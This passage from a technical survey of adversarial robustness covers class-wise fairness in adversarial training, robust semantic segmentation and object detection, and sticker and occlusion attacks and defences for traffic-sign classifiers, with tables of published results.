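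Clean accuracy is an imperfect guide to which classes are vulnerable. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) illustrates this with three groups of artificial points. A classifier labels all three about equally well, but one group is much closer to the decision boundary, so smaller changes are enough to push its points across. Xu and colleagues found a small-scale example in cars and ships, which have almost equal clean accuracy but differ by 6.5 points under attack.

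### One narrow and one wide class

The theoretical model of Xu and colleagues has two equally common classes. The examples of each follow a normal distribution, and one class is more spread out than the other. In one dimension, suppose that the narrow class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the wide class has mean +2 and standard deviation 2. A classifier chooses a threshold t and assigns everything below it to the narrow class. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the clean accuracies are

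narrow: Φ(t + 2)  wide: Φ((2 − t)/2)

The average is highest at t = −0.34, where the two density curves cross. This threshold is left of the midpoint because the wide class spreads further into the middle.

Now let an attacker move any example by up to ε = 1. The most damaging move is always towards the other class, so the attack has the same effect as shifting the means to −1 and +1. The robust accuracies are then

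narrow: Φ(t + 1)  wide: Φ((1 − t)/2)

and the best threshold moves to t = 0.24.

| | Best clean threshold, −0.34 | Best robust threshold, 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow class, clean | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Wide class, clean | 87.9% | 81.1% |
| Average, clean | 91.5% | 89.9% |
| Narrow class, robust | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Wide class, robust | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| Average, robust | 74.7% | 77.0% |

Robust training raises average robust accuracy by 2.3 points, but the wide class loses ten points of robust accuracy and nearly seven of clean accuracy. The two classes had almost the same robust accuracy before the threshold moved and were 24 points apart afterwards.

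The threshold moves because attacked narrow-class examples are denser around it than attacked wide-class examples, about twice as dense at −0.34. Moving it slightly to the right therefore corrects about two narrow-class errors for every wide-class error it adds, and the training goal depends only on the total number of errors.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers in any number of dimensions, the threshold always moves toward the wide class as long as the attack budget is smaller than the distance from each class mean to the midpoint in each dimension. In theory, this answers the objection about error rates. Total clean errors rise only slightly in the example, but they rise sharply in the wide class and fall in the narrow one. This difference cannot appear in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, because its two classes are mirror images and lose the same amount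 of accuracy.

The model explains the direction of the inequality better than its size. It predicts that adversarial training raises clean accuracy on the easier class, but PGD training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy even for cars. It also gives the standard classifier a robust accuracy of 75%, while real standard networks have none. Because the model has only two classes, it cannot represent that cats are closer to dogs than to trucks.

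### Weights and budgets for individual classes

The obvious remedy is to count mistakes on weak classes more heavily. Benz and colleagues tried a simple version. After each epoch, they raised a class's weight in the loss by 0.05 if its accuracy was below average and lowered it by 0.05 if it was above. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about seven points, but the average over all classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%.

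Fair Robust Learning (FRL), the method of Xu and colleagues, starts from an adversarially trained model and limits how far any class's error may exceed the average, for example to five points. It checks this on held-out images and raises the weight of only the classes that break the limit. Like TRADES, it treats clean errors and boundary errors separately, with a weight for each.

Weights alone did not equalise the boundary errors. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on boundary errors for deer, these errors fell but clean errors on deer rose. FRL therefore also gives weak classes a larger attack budget during training. With B for a class's boundary error, τ for the limit and α for a step size, the class's budget changes as follows:

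ε ← ε · exp( α(B − τ) )

The budget can grow to 16/255 during training, while the test budget stays at 8/255. In Xu and colleagues' own tests under PGD, adjusting both weights and budgets raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 17.3% to 30.5% and the average from 43.6% to 47.3%. Average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Part of the improvement in average robust accuracy probably comes from training on stronger attacks.

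Two later methods also combine class weights with class budgets. CFA, by Wei and colleagues, trains from scratch and adjusts each class's settings throughout training according to that class's robust accuracy. DAFA, by Lee and colleagues, chooses weights and budgets that shift robustness between similar classes, for instance from dogs to cats.

*FERD* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) instead changes the number of images per class. It trains a small network to imitate a robust one on generated images, and it generates more images of weak classes. The weakest class received 31% of all generated images. Compared with generating the same number of images for every class, this raised worst-class robust accuracy under PGD from 34.6% to 38.6% and lowered average clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

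### Training for the worst class

WAT, by Li and Liu, replaces the average in the training goal with a maximum. If Rₖ is the average loss on attacked images of class k, the goal is

min over θ of [ max over k of Rₖ ]

Training on the single worst class at each step would be unstable, so WAT spreads the weight over all classes and shifts it towards those with high losses.

Zhi and colleagues propose a compromise between the average and the maximum, called CODAT. It considers all class weightings within a set distance η of equal weights and trains against the worst of them. They show that this amounts to minimising

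mean(Rₖ) + √( η · variance(Rₖ) )

so the training penalises differences between classes directly. With η = 0.25 and ten classes, a class whose loss is two standard deviations above the mean gets a weight of 20% instead of 10%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CODAT reached an average of 46.6% under AutoAttack and 32.3% on the worst class, compared with 47.0% and 18.8% for PGD training and 46.8% and 30.9% for WAT.

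*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) adds a penalty on the confusion matrix's spectral norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size. It reports better worst-class robustness than several existing methods achieve without the penalty.

### Soft labels that depend on the class

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, ABSLD, that changes the labels. A large robust network, the teacher, gives a probability for every class, and a smaller student network learns to match these soft labels. Dividing the teacher's output scores by a lower temperature makes the labels sharper, and a higher temperature makes them smoother. If the teacher's scores are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" and we ignore the other classes, the label is 88% cat at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and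 62% at 2.

After each epoch, ABSLD lowers the temperature for classes on which the student's loss is above average and raises it for the others. Lower temperatures make the labels sharper, which gives the student a stronger training signal. ABSLD keeps separate temperatures for clean and attacked images.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the idea without a teacher. They used smoothed labels, which give some probability to wrong classes, and varied the amount of smoothing by class. Under AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy rose from 18.0% to 25.7%, while average accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.1%. The benefit therefore does not require a teacher, although using one raises both accuracies further.

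The table shows their comparison of the main remedies on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, under AutoAttack at 8/255. ABSLD builds on RSLAD, which uses the same kind of teacher but no class-specific temperatures.

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.0% | 63.9% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 81.5% | 67.6% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
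| FRL | 82.3% | 64.6% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| CFA | 78.6% | 63.6% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| DAFA | 82.1% | 67.6% | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| WAT | 81.1% | 69.4% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| RSLAD | 82.9% | 66.3% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD | 83.0% | 68.1% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

The remedies show much larger gains over PGD training than over TRADES. TRADES gives no class special treatment, yet its worst-class robust accuracy is already nine points higher than that of PGD training. WAT raises worst-class robust accuracy by less than four points over TRADES, and its average is two points lower. DAFA raises it by three points over TRADES with almost the same average. CFA improves the average more than the worst class, and its clean accuracy is nearly three points lower than that of TRADES.

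ABSLD has the highest worst-class accuracy, but much of its high average comes from the teacher. Compared with RSLAD, it gains 5.5 points on the worst class and loses one point of average accuracy. Adding class weights and class budgets to ABSLD brings the worst class to 35.0% and the average to 49.2%. This trade-off is favourable if attacks on weak classes are expected, but the worst class is still 14 points below the average.

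### What to report besides the average

Worst-class accuracy is the most useful single addition to the average, because it limits what an attacker can gain by choosing which class to attack. It can be misleading on its own, since a model can raise its accuracy on cats by answering "cat" more often. When Benz and colleagues gave cats 100 times the normal weight in standard training, accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. A confusion matrix under attack would reveal this problem by showing how many other animals the model classified as cats. It also shows which mistakes an attacker can cause, which may matter more than the number of mistakes.

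Differences between classes should be measured relative to the average. Zhao and colleagues do this by dividing the standard deviation of the class-wise accuracies by their mean. Shah and colleagues report that more robust models have larger differences between classes, but they use the plain gap between the highest and lowest GF-Scores, which grows when all the scores rise by the same proportion. They also calculate the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the mean, and find the opposite pattern, since the five models with the highest average scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients.

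Raw GF-Scores are also hard to compare between models. Two of the 17 models have nearly equal robust accuracy on RobustBench, 73.7% and 72.9%, but average GF-Scores of 0.105 and 0.488. This gap in scores must come largely from how confident the models are. The GF-Score is therefore better for ranking the classes within one model than for comparing how evenly two models perform across classes.

A weak attack can understate the differences between classes. Tian and colleagues modified PGD by multiplying the network's output scores by a constant before computing the loss. Against a model trained with MART, this lowered average robust accuracy from 58.2% to 54.3%. The drop was larger in two classes where robust accuracy was already low, from 35.4% to 26.3% for cats and from 37.7% to 27.5% for deer, while cars fell by less than a point.

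If classes have different numbers of test images, as they often do in traffic-sign datasets, the ordinary average gives more weight to the common ones. For example, a model with a robust accuracy of 60% on 900 images of a common class and 10% on 100 images of a rare one would average 55% over images but 35% over classes. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) calls the average over classes "balanced accuracy" for clean images and "balanced robustness" for images under attack.

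Class-wise accuracies also have larger sampling errors than the average. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a measured accuracy of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. ABSLD's lead of 1.5 points over WAT on the worst class could easily be due to chance. Results also vary between papers. Zhao and colleagues measured 28.1% for FRL's worst class and 29.5% for WAT's, while Zhi and colleagues measured 26.4% and 30.9%. The gain of 5.5 points from RSLAD to ABSLD is less likely to be due to the choice of test images.

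Shah and colleagues derive a more cautious margin that covers all ten classes at once. With 1,000 images per class, each GF-Score is within 0.069 of its true value with 95% confidence, and the measured gap between the best and worst classes is within 0.137 of its true value. Three of their 17 models have a measured gap smaller than 0.137, so under this margin the classes in those models could be equally robust.

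CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the lowest accuracy among its 100 classes is partly due to chance. If every class had a true robust accuracy of 25%, the lowest measured figure would typically be about 15% and the highest about 36%. Zhi and colleagues report that CODAT raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack on this dataset from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image. Zhao and colleagues instead average the weakest tenth of the classes, which covers 1,000 images. By that measure, ABSLD scored 5.6% and RSLAD 3.7%, while their averages over all classes were 25.4% and 26.5%.

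## Semantic segmentation: robustness when every pixel needs a label

Because semantic segmentation labels every pixel, an average score can hide failures within a single image and differences between classes. The first adversarially trained segmentation models appeared robust and appeared to lose almost no clean accuracy, but stronger attacks later reduced their robust accuracy to about zero. Some newer models withstand small perturbations while losing little clean accuracy, but they needed much more thorough training.

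### Pixel accuracy and intersection-over-union

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels a model labels correctly. Suppose a street scene has 10,000 pixels, of which 9,000 show road, 800 a car and 200 a pedestrian. A model that labels the pedestrian as road and gets everything else right has a pixel accuracy of 98%.

Intersection-over-union (IoU) is harsher on this mistake. For each class it divides the correctly labelled pixels by all the pixels that belong to the class or that the model assigned to it:

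IoU = true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The car scores 100%, the road 9,000/9,200 = 97.8%, and the pedestrian 0%. The mean over classes, or mIoU, is 65.9%.

Researchers usually pool pixel counts over the whole test set before computing each class's IoU, which gives large objects more weight. If a model labels a bird of 10,000 pixels perfectly in one picture and misses a bird of 100 pixels in another, the pooled IoU for birds is 99%, while the average of the two pictures' IoUs is 50%. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity report both versions in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, and the choice matters a great deal under attack.

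Pixel accuracy can also be high for trivial reasons. In PASCAL VOC, a common dataset with 20 object classes, background makes up 74% of the validation pixels. A model that predicted "background" everywhere would have a pixel accuracy of 74% under any attack, but an mIoU of only 3.5%.

### One perturbation for every pixel

An attacker has a single perturbation δ with which to change 100,000 or more labels. The obvious way to adapt PGD is to raise the sum of the losses over all pixels a:

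max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Σₐ L(f(x + δ)ₐ, yₐ)

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain why this works badly with cross-entropy, the usual loss. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class. It has no upper limit, and its gradient is largest for the pixels that are most wrong. With two classes, the gradient at the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, so a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 has about ten times the influence of a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9. The attack can therefore keep raising the loss on pixels that are already misclassified while the others stay correct. This is not a problem in ordinary classification, because the attack has succeeded once the image's one label is wrong.

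Croce and colleagues tried three other losses. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, and its gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches zero. In the same two-pixel example, it gives the misclassified pixel about a third less influence than the correctly classified one. Masked cross-entropy ignores misclassified pixels, at the risk that some of them become correct again. A balanced version also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

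The balanced loss targets mIoU, which an attacker cannot minimise one image at a time because it is computed over the whole test set. The accuracy on a class is its IoU with false positives left out of the denominator, so it is never lower than the IoU. The average class accuracy is therefore an upper bound on mIoU, and an attack that lowers this average also lowers the bound.

Their test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), runs each of the three losses for 300 steps and keeps the most damaging results. Each run starts at twice the permitted perturbation size, drops to 1.5 times and then to the permitted size, and projects the perturbation into the smaller ball at each drop. Unlike AutoAttack, SEA has no black-box component, so it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks gradients.

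Attacks have continued to improve. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q) and raises q during the attack. The attack first favours pixels that the model labels correctly with high confidence, and ends by using ordinary cross-entropy. Across three datasets, it had a better average rank than five earlier attacks, including two of the SEA losses. Stronger attacks may therefore lower the robust scores reported below.

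### Earlier robust models under stronger attacks

DDC-AT (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2021) was the first thorough attempt at adversarial training for segmentation. Its clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC is 76.0%, close to standard models. With a perturbation budget of only 2/255, the SEA attack reduced its pixel accuracy to 0.2% and its mIoU to 0.1%. CosPGD, an older attack, reduced them to 7.1% and 3.9% with the same number of steps.

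Gu and colleagues reported an mIoU of 17.0% at 8/255 for SegPGD-AT. They did not release the model, so Halmosi and colleagues retrained it with the published code and ran ten attacks on each image. Under these attacks, its mIoU was 0.02%. The retrained model was not an exact copy, since its clean mIoU was 51.6% and the published figure was 74.5%. But every other model Halmosi's group tested with the same kind of training, in which half of each batch is clean, also had an mIoU near zero under attack.

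The training was too weak to make these models robust, but they appeared successful because the tests were also too weak to reveal this. They kept their clean accuracy because they had gained almost no robustness, which is why they seemed to escape the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

Halmosi and colleagues then trained the same architectures on attacked images only, at 8/255. With PSPNet, a common segmentation network, and the SegPGD attack, the results were:

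| Dataset | Training | Clean pixel accuracy | Clean mIoU | Robust pixel accuracy | Robust mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Standard | 91.9% | 68.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | Attacked images only | 79.1% | 23.3% | 46.2% | 5.9% |
| Cityscapes | Standard | 93.1% | 66.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cityscapes | Attacked images only | 83.3% | 31.2% | 69.8% | 20.3% |

On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the gain in robustness is real, but clean mIoU falls by more than half. On PASCAL VOC, the model is barely useful. Its clean pixel accuracy is only five points higher than labeling every pixel "background" would give, and under attack it falls below that baseline.

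### Starting from a robust backbone

A segmentation network has a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns them into a label for each pixel. Developers normally take the backbone from a classifier trained on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues instead took it from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, then trained the whole network on images attacked with five PGD steps at 4/255. The table lists pixel accuracy, then mIoU, with robust scores measured using SEA. UPerNet and Segmenter are segmentation designs, used here with small modern backbones. ADE20K has 150 classes plus background and is much harder than PASCAL VOC.

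| Dataset and network | Backbone at start | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, UPerNet | Standard | 50 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| PASCAL VOC, UPerNet | Robust | 50 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| PASCAL VOC, UPerNet | Standard | 300 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet | Standard | 128 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 24.5 / 3.3 |
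| ADE20K, UPerNet | Robust | 128 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter | Standard | 128 | 67.7 / 26.8 | 49.0 / 11.1 | 25.1 / 3.1 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter | Robust | 128 | 69.1 / 28.7 | 55.3 / 14.9 | 33.3 / 5.3 |

With standard training, the same UPerNet has 93.4% pixel accuracy and 77.2% mIoU on clean PASCAL VOC images, but an attack of just 1/255 reduces these to 4.9% and 0.6%. Compared with this model, adversarial training from a robust backbone lowers clean pixel accuracy by 0.7 points and clean mIoU by 2.0 points, and keeps the model usable under attacks of 4/255. This trade-off is much better than on CIFAR-10, although the perturbation budget is half as large.

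The robust backbone mainly saves time. On PASCAL VOC, six times as many epochs from a standard backbone gave almost the same scores. But with short, cheap training the starting point was decisive. After 50 epochs with two attack steps, the network with the standard backbone had an mIoU of 0.1% at 4/255, and the one with the robust backbone had 60.8%. Two steps and 50 epochs are enough to train a robust ImageNet classifier, so segmentation evidently needs more. (These savings leave out the cost of training the robust classifier, which developers can usually download.)

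Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on ADE20K. Croce and colleagues' two-step run from a standard backbone gained almost no robustness there, so its clean scores of 73.4% pixel accuracy and 36.4% mIoU roughly indicate what standard training would achieve. Compared with those scores, the robust UPerNet is about three points lower in pixel accuracy and five in mIoU, and an attack at 4/255 then removes nearly half of its remaining mIoU. Weak training and weak testing are less convincing explanations for this result, so ADE20K may be a harder case.

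Halmosi and colleagues are more critical of the PASCAL VOC models. At 8/255, their ten attacks left the smaller model with a pooled mIoU of 32.8%, close to the SEA figure, but the image-wise mIoU, averaged over separate images, fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. They conclude that the model is robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. In their examples, the attacked model misses small birds completely but still labels much of a large one correctly. Stray errors may account for part of the fall, because a class that is absent from an image scores zero if the model assigns even one pixel to it. The test also allowed perturbations twice as large as those in training. Even so, the image-wise score matters when such a model is used to find distant pedestrians.

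Some newer work has not yet been tested against a strong enough attack. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate training images by first attacking pixels that the model labels correctly but with little confidence, then spreading the attack to more confident ones. For DeepLabv3 on PASCAL VOC, the paper reports a clean mIoU of 71.5% and a robust mIoU of 26.6% at 8/255, compared with 65.8% and 25.1% for ordinary PGD training and 76.2% and 5.5% for standard training. The strongest attack tested has only 20 steps, and going from 10 steps to 20 had already lowered the new model's robust mIoU by 13 points, so the 300 steps of SEA would probably lower it further. The training also mixes clean and attacked images, as DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT did. The gain in robustness over PGD training therefore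 remains unproven, although the gain in clean mIoU does not depend on the strength of the test attack.

### Object detection

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, have a similar history. They are often scored by AP50, which combines precision and recall and counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested AARD, a defence with a reported AP50 of 41.5% under attack. Using the released model and the same budget of 8/255, they changed only PGD's step size, from 8/255 to 2/255. AP50 fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an undefended detector. AARD relies on a component that recognises attacked images, and this component failed when the attack took many small steps.

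Li, Chen and Hu also compared standard and robust backbones. Each cell shows clean AP50 followed by AP50 under a 20-step PGD attack on the detector's classification loss. The perturbation bound is 8/255 on PASCAL VOC and 4/255 on COCO, a larger dataset with 80 classes.

| Dataset and detector | Standard training | Adversarial, standard backbone | Adversarial, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, SSD | 76.2 / 1.3 | 54.8 / 20.7 | 58.2 / 25.2 |
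| PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN | 80.4 / 0.1 | 58.5 / 19.0 | 69.7 / 32.2 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| COCO, FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| COCO, DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

A robust backbone improves the clean and robust scores of every detector, but clean scores still drop by 11 to 18 points, far more than for segmentation on PASCAL VOC. Longer training from a standard backbone did not close the gap for detectors. When Li, Chen and Hu trained the robust backbone at the full learning rate instead of a tenth of it, Faster R-CNN scored only 54.2% clean and 21.2% robust on PASCAL VOC, apparently because the later training had destroyed most of what the backbone had learned. A stronger robust backbone, ConvNeXt-T, raised the COCO scores of Faster R-CNN to 55.4% clean and 32.4% robust.

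In detection, too, accuracy falls most, proportionally, on small objects. Under attack, the Faster R-CNN with the original robust backbone keeps 55% of its clean score on large COCO objects and 37% on small ones, measured by a stricter version of average precision.

These tests all use Lp-bounded attacks, but someone trying to evade a camera is more likely to wear a printed pattern. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train detectors on images that combine strong local patches with a faint perturbation of the whole image. Their person detector reached an average precision of 60.2% and 56.4% against two kinds of adversarial clothing, the first of which is 29.7 points above the best earlier defence. Larger patches alone made training collapse, perhaps because they covered too much of each object.

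Detectors can also gain robustness without adversarial training. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026) limits how much most layers of an SSD detector can amplify a change in their input. On the driving dataset KITTI, with an L2 budget of 1, one version raised AP50 under attack from 22.9% to 53.8%, while clean AP50 barely changed (79.8% to 80.0%). That budget is very small for 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about a seventh of a brightness level. On PASCAL VOC, the same design lowered clean AP50 from 78.7% to 65.1%, about as much as adversarial training did (64.1%). Under the classification attack with an L2 budget of 5, its AP50 was only 2.7%, compared with 16.8% for the adversarially trained detector.

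## Traffic signs: what adversarial training gains and loses

Traffic signs should be easy to classify because road authorities design them to be easy to tell apart, and networks with standard training classify about 99% of unaltered signs correctly. In a 2021 experiment on German signs, mild adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 26 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Stronger training lowered clean accuracy much more and added almost no accuracy against the same attack. The adversarially trained networks also remained vulnerable to stickers and did worse than the standard network in fog.

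Most of this research uses two datasets. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has about 52,000 pictures in 43 classes. LISA has about 7,000 pictures of 47 kinds of American sign, but researchers usually keep only the 16 or 17 most common kinds. They normally crop each picture to the sign and resize it to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Twelve German signs

In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) used adversarially trained networks as baselines for a defence that adds logical rules. They trained GTSRB-CNN, an older convolutional network for signs, on 14,880 images of 12 sign types from GTSRB and tested it on another 3,888. Training used 40 PGD steps per image. At budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, ordinary PGD training made no progress, so they used a curriculum that started with a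 small budget and gradually raised it. The test attack was white-box PGD with 1,000 steps.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.38% | 67.31% | 43.13% | 13.50% | 3.63% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 97.94% | 87.94% | 68.85% | 38.66% | 8.77% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 93.72% | 84.21% | 71.76% | 43.16% | 13.01% |
| Adversarial, 16/255 | 84.54% | 78.58% | 71.89% | 55.99% | 19.55% |
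| Adversarial, 32/255 | 74.74% | 70.24% | 65.61% | 56.22% | 29.04% |

At a test budget of 8/255, training at 4/255 gave 1,000 more correct answers on the attacked test images than standard training, and 56 fewer on the clean ones. Raising the training budget to 8/255 gained another 113 correct answers on attacked images and lost 164 on clean ones. Raising it again to 16/255 gained only five on attacked images, which is well within chance, and lost another 357 on clean ones.

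Whether a step is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of all signs carries an attack of 8/255, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

By this measure, training at 4/255 beats standard training once q exceeds about 5%. Training at 8/255 beats training at 4/255 only if q is above 59%, and training at 16/255 beats training at 8/255 only if q is above 98%. (This treats all mistakes as equally costly, which they are not on a road.)

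The later gains are small partly because the test budget is small. Against attacks of 16/255, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased robust accuracy by 13 points and lowered clean accuracy by the same nine points.

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is no worse on traffic signs than on ordinary images. Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy on signs by 5.7 points and raised robust accuracy by 28.6 points. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 11.7 points and robust accuracy rose by 50. The gain on signs is smaller mainly because the standard network already withstood 43% of the attacks, while standard CIFAR-10 networks withstand none.

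That 43% may be too high. PGD can stall on a very confident network, and a network with 99% clean accuracy is likely to be confident. If so, adversarial training gained more than the table shows. Attacks that Gürel and colleagues built on a substitute network lowered accuracy less than white-box attacks did, so there is no obvious gradient masking. AutoAttack would be a much better check, though.

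### The same training on American signs

Adversarial training did far better in an earlier experiment on LISA. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained LISA-CNN, a network with three convolutional layers, on 3,509 pictures of 16 signs. They doubled the budget at each stage of a curriculum and tested on 1,148 pictures with 20 PGD steps.

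| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.69% | 61.58% | 24.65% | 5.14% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 99.13% | 91.90% | 56.53% | 12.02% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 98.72% | 93.64% | 76.22% | 28.13% |
| Adversarial, 16/255 | 96.95% | 92.51% | 86.76% | 54.01% |
| Adversarial, 32/255 | 65.63% | 50.78% | 46.08% | 36.49% |

On LISA, training at 16/255 raised accuracy under an 8/255 attack by 62 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than two. On the German signs, the same training budget raised accuracy under attack by 29 points and lowered clean accuracy by 15. The test attack on LISA was weaker, but this probably explains little of the difference. Increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered the robust accuracy of the network trained at 16/255 by less than a point, and the number of attack steps doesn't affect clean accuracy.

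Adversarial training therefore does not always bring small gains and large losses on traffic signs. The two experiments differ in dataset, network and training recipe, and neither group varied these factors one at a time.

### Stickers on stop signs

An attacker at the roadside cannot shift every pixel by eight levels but can put stickers on a sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worked out how to design stickers that keep working as a car approaches. They look for the change δ that minimises

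λ‖M · δ‖ + N(δ) + average over photographs i of L( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y* )

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, so the background stays unchanged. The photographs xᵢ show the sign from many distances and angles, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match each photograph. The loss L is low when the network gives the attacker's chosen label y*. The first term keeps the change small, and N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

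To decide where to place the mask, they first let the change cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few spots. They then put the stickers on those spots and ran the optimisation again.

Eykholt and colleagues photographed a stop sign with these stickers from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. LISA-CNN labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time, and GTSRB-CNN labelled it "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of the 15 pictures. In video from a moving car, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames against LISA-CNN and 87.5% against GTSRB-CNN. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reproduced the attack on LISA-CNN, which misclassified every attacked sign.

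Later attacks have been simpler or harder to notice. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) found positions where one or two plain black or white stickers made LISA-CNN misclassify every street sign tested. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put an adversarial pattern around the sign's edge, where drivers are less likely to notice it, and reached success rates of up to 90%.

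Stickers change pixels by far more than the L∞ limit used in training. Gürel and colleagues digitally added Eykholt's stickers to 40 pictures of stop signs. The standard network recognised 2 of them. The networks adversarially trained with limits of 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 recognised 5, 15, 20 and 13 respectively.

Even the best result, 50%, has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and that network recognised only 35 of the 40 signs without stickers. The result may also overstate the network's robustness, because every network faced the same stickers and none were designed specifically against the adversarially trained networks. Wu and colleagues also applied stickers digitally to 40 stop signs, but optimised them against each network. Accuracy was 25% for the standard network and 42.5% for the best adversarially trained one.

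### Training on occlusions

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for this weakness. L∞ attacks might be too hard for a network to learn from, or they might be too different from stickers. The measurements support the second explanation. The network that scored 42.5% against stickers scored 86.8% against L∞ attacks of 8/255, so it had learned to resist the kind of attack it was trained on.

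Their remedy was to change the attack used in training. In a rectangular occlusion attack, the attacker covers a small rectangle of the picture with any pattern. The program finds one in two steps:

1. It slides a plain grey rectangle over the picture and keeps the position that raises the loss most.
2. It runs PGD on the pixels inside that rectangle only, with a very large budget.

Trying every position is slow, so a faster version tries only the ten positions where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. Training on the resulting pictures is called defence against occlusion attacks (DOA). With a 7 × 7 rectangle, about 5% of the picture, DOA raised accuracy against stickers on LISA to 90.5%. The network still recognised every clean stop sign, but its clean accuracy across all 16 signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. The faster version scored 84% against stickers and 95.8% on clean signs.

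DOA doesn't require advance knowledge of the stickers' shape. It trains on one rectangle that may be anywhere in the picture, yet it helped against Eykholt's attack, which uses several small rectangles in fixed places. It also helped against a single large patch covering 10% of the picture, where accuracy was 88.4% with DOA, 70.2% with L∞ training and 58.6% with standard training.

However, DOA does not protect against faint changes to the whole picture, and can make them more damaging. When Gürel and colleagues trained GTSRB-CNN with DOA using a 5 × 5 rectangle, the network recognised 36 of the 40 signs with stickers, but its accuracy under L∞ attacks of 8/255 was 28.8%, compared with 43.1% for the standard network. With a 7 × 7 rectangle, accuracy under the same attacks was 9.8%.

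The 7 × 7 version also recognised only 13 of the 40 signs with stickers, although that rectangle size had worked best for Wu and colleagues. It recognised only 23 without stickers, so something had gone wrong with stop signs in particular. Training on the right kind of attack is evidently not always enough, and a single training run is weak evidence for or against a method.

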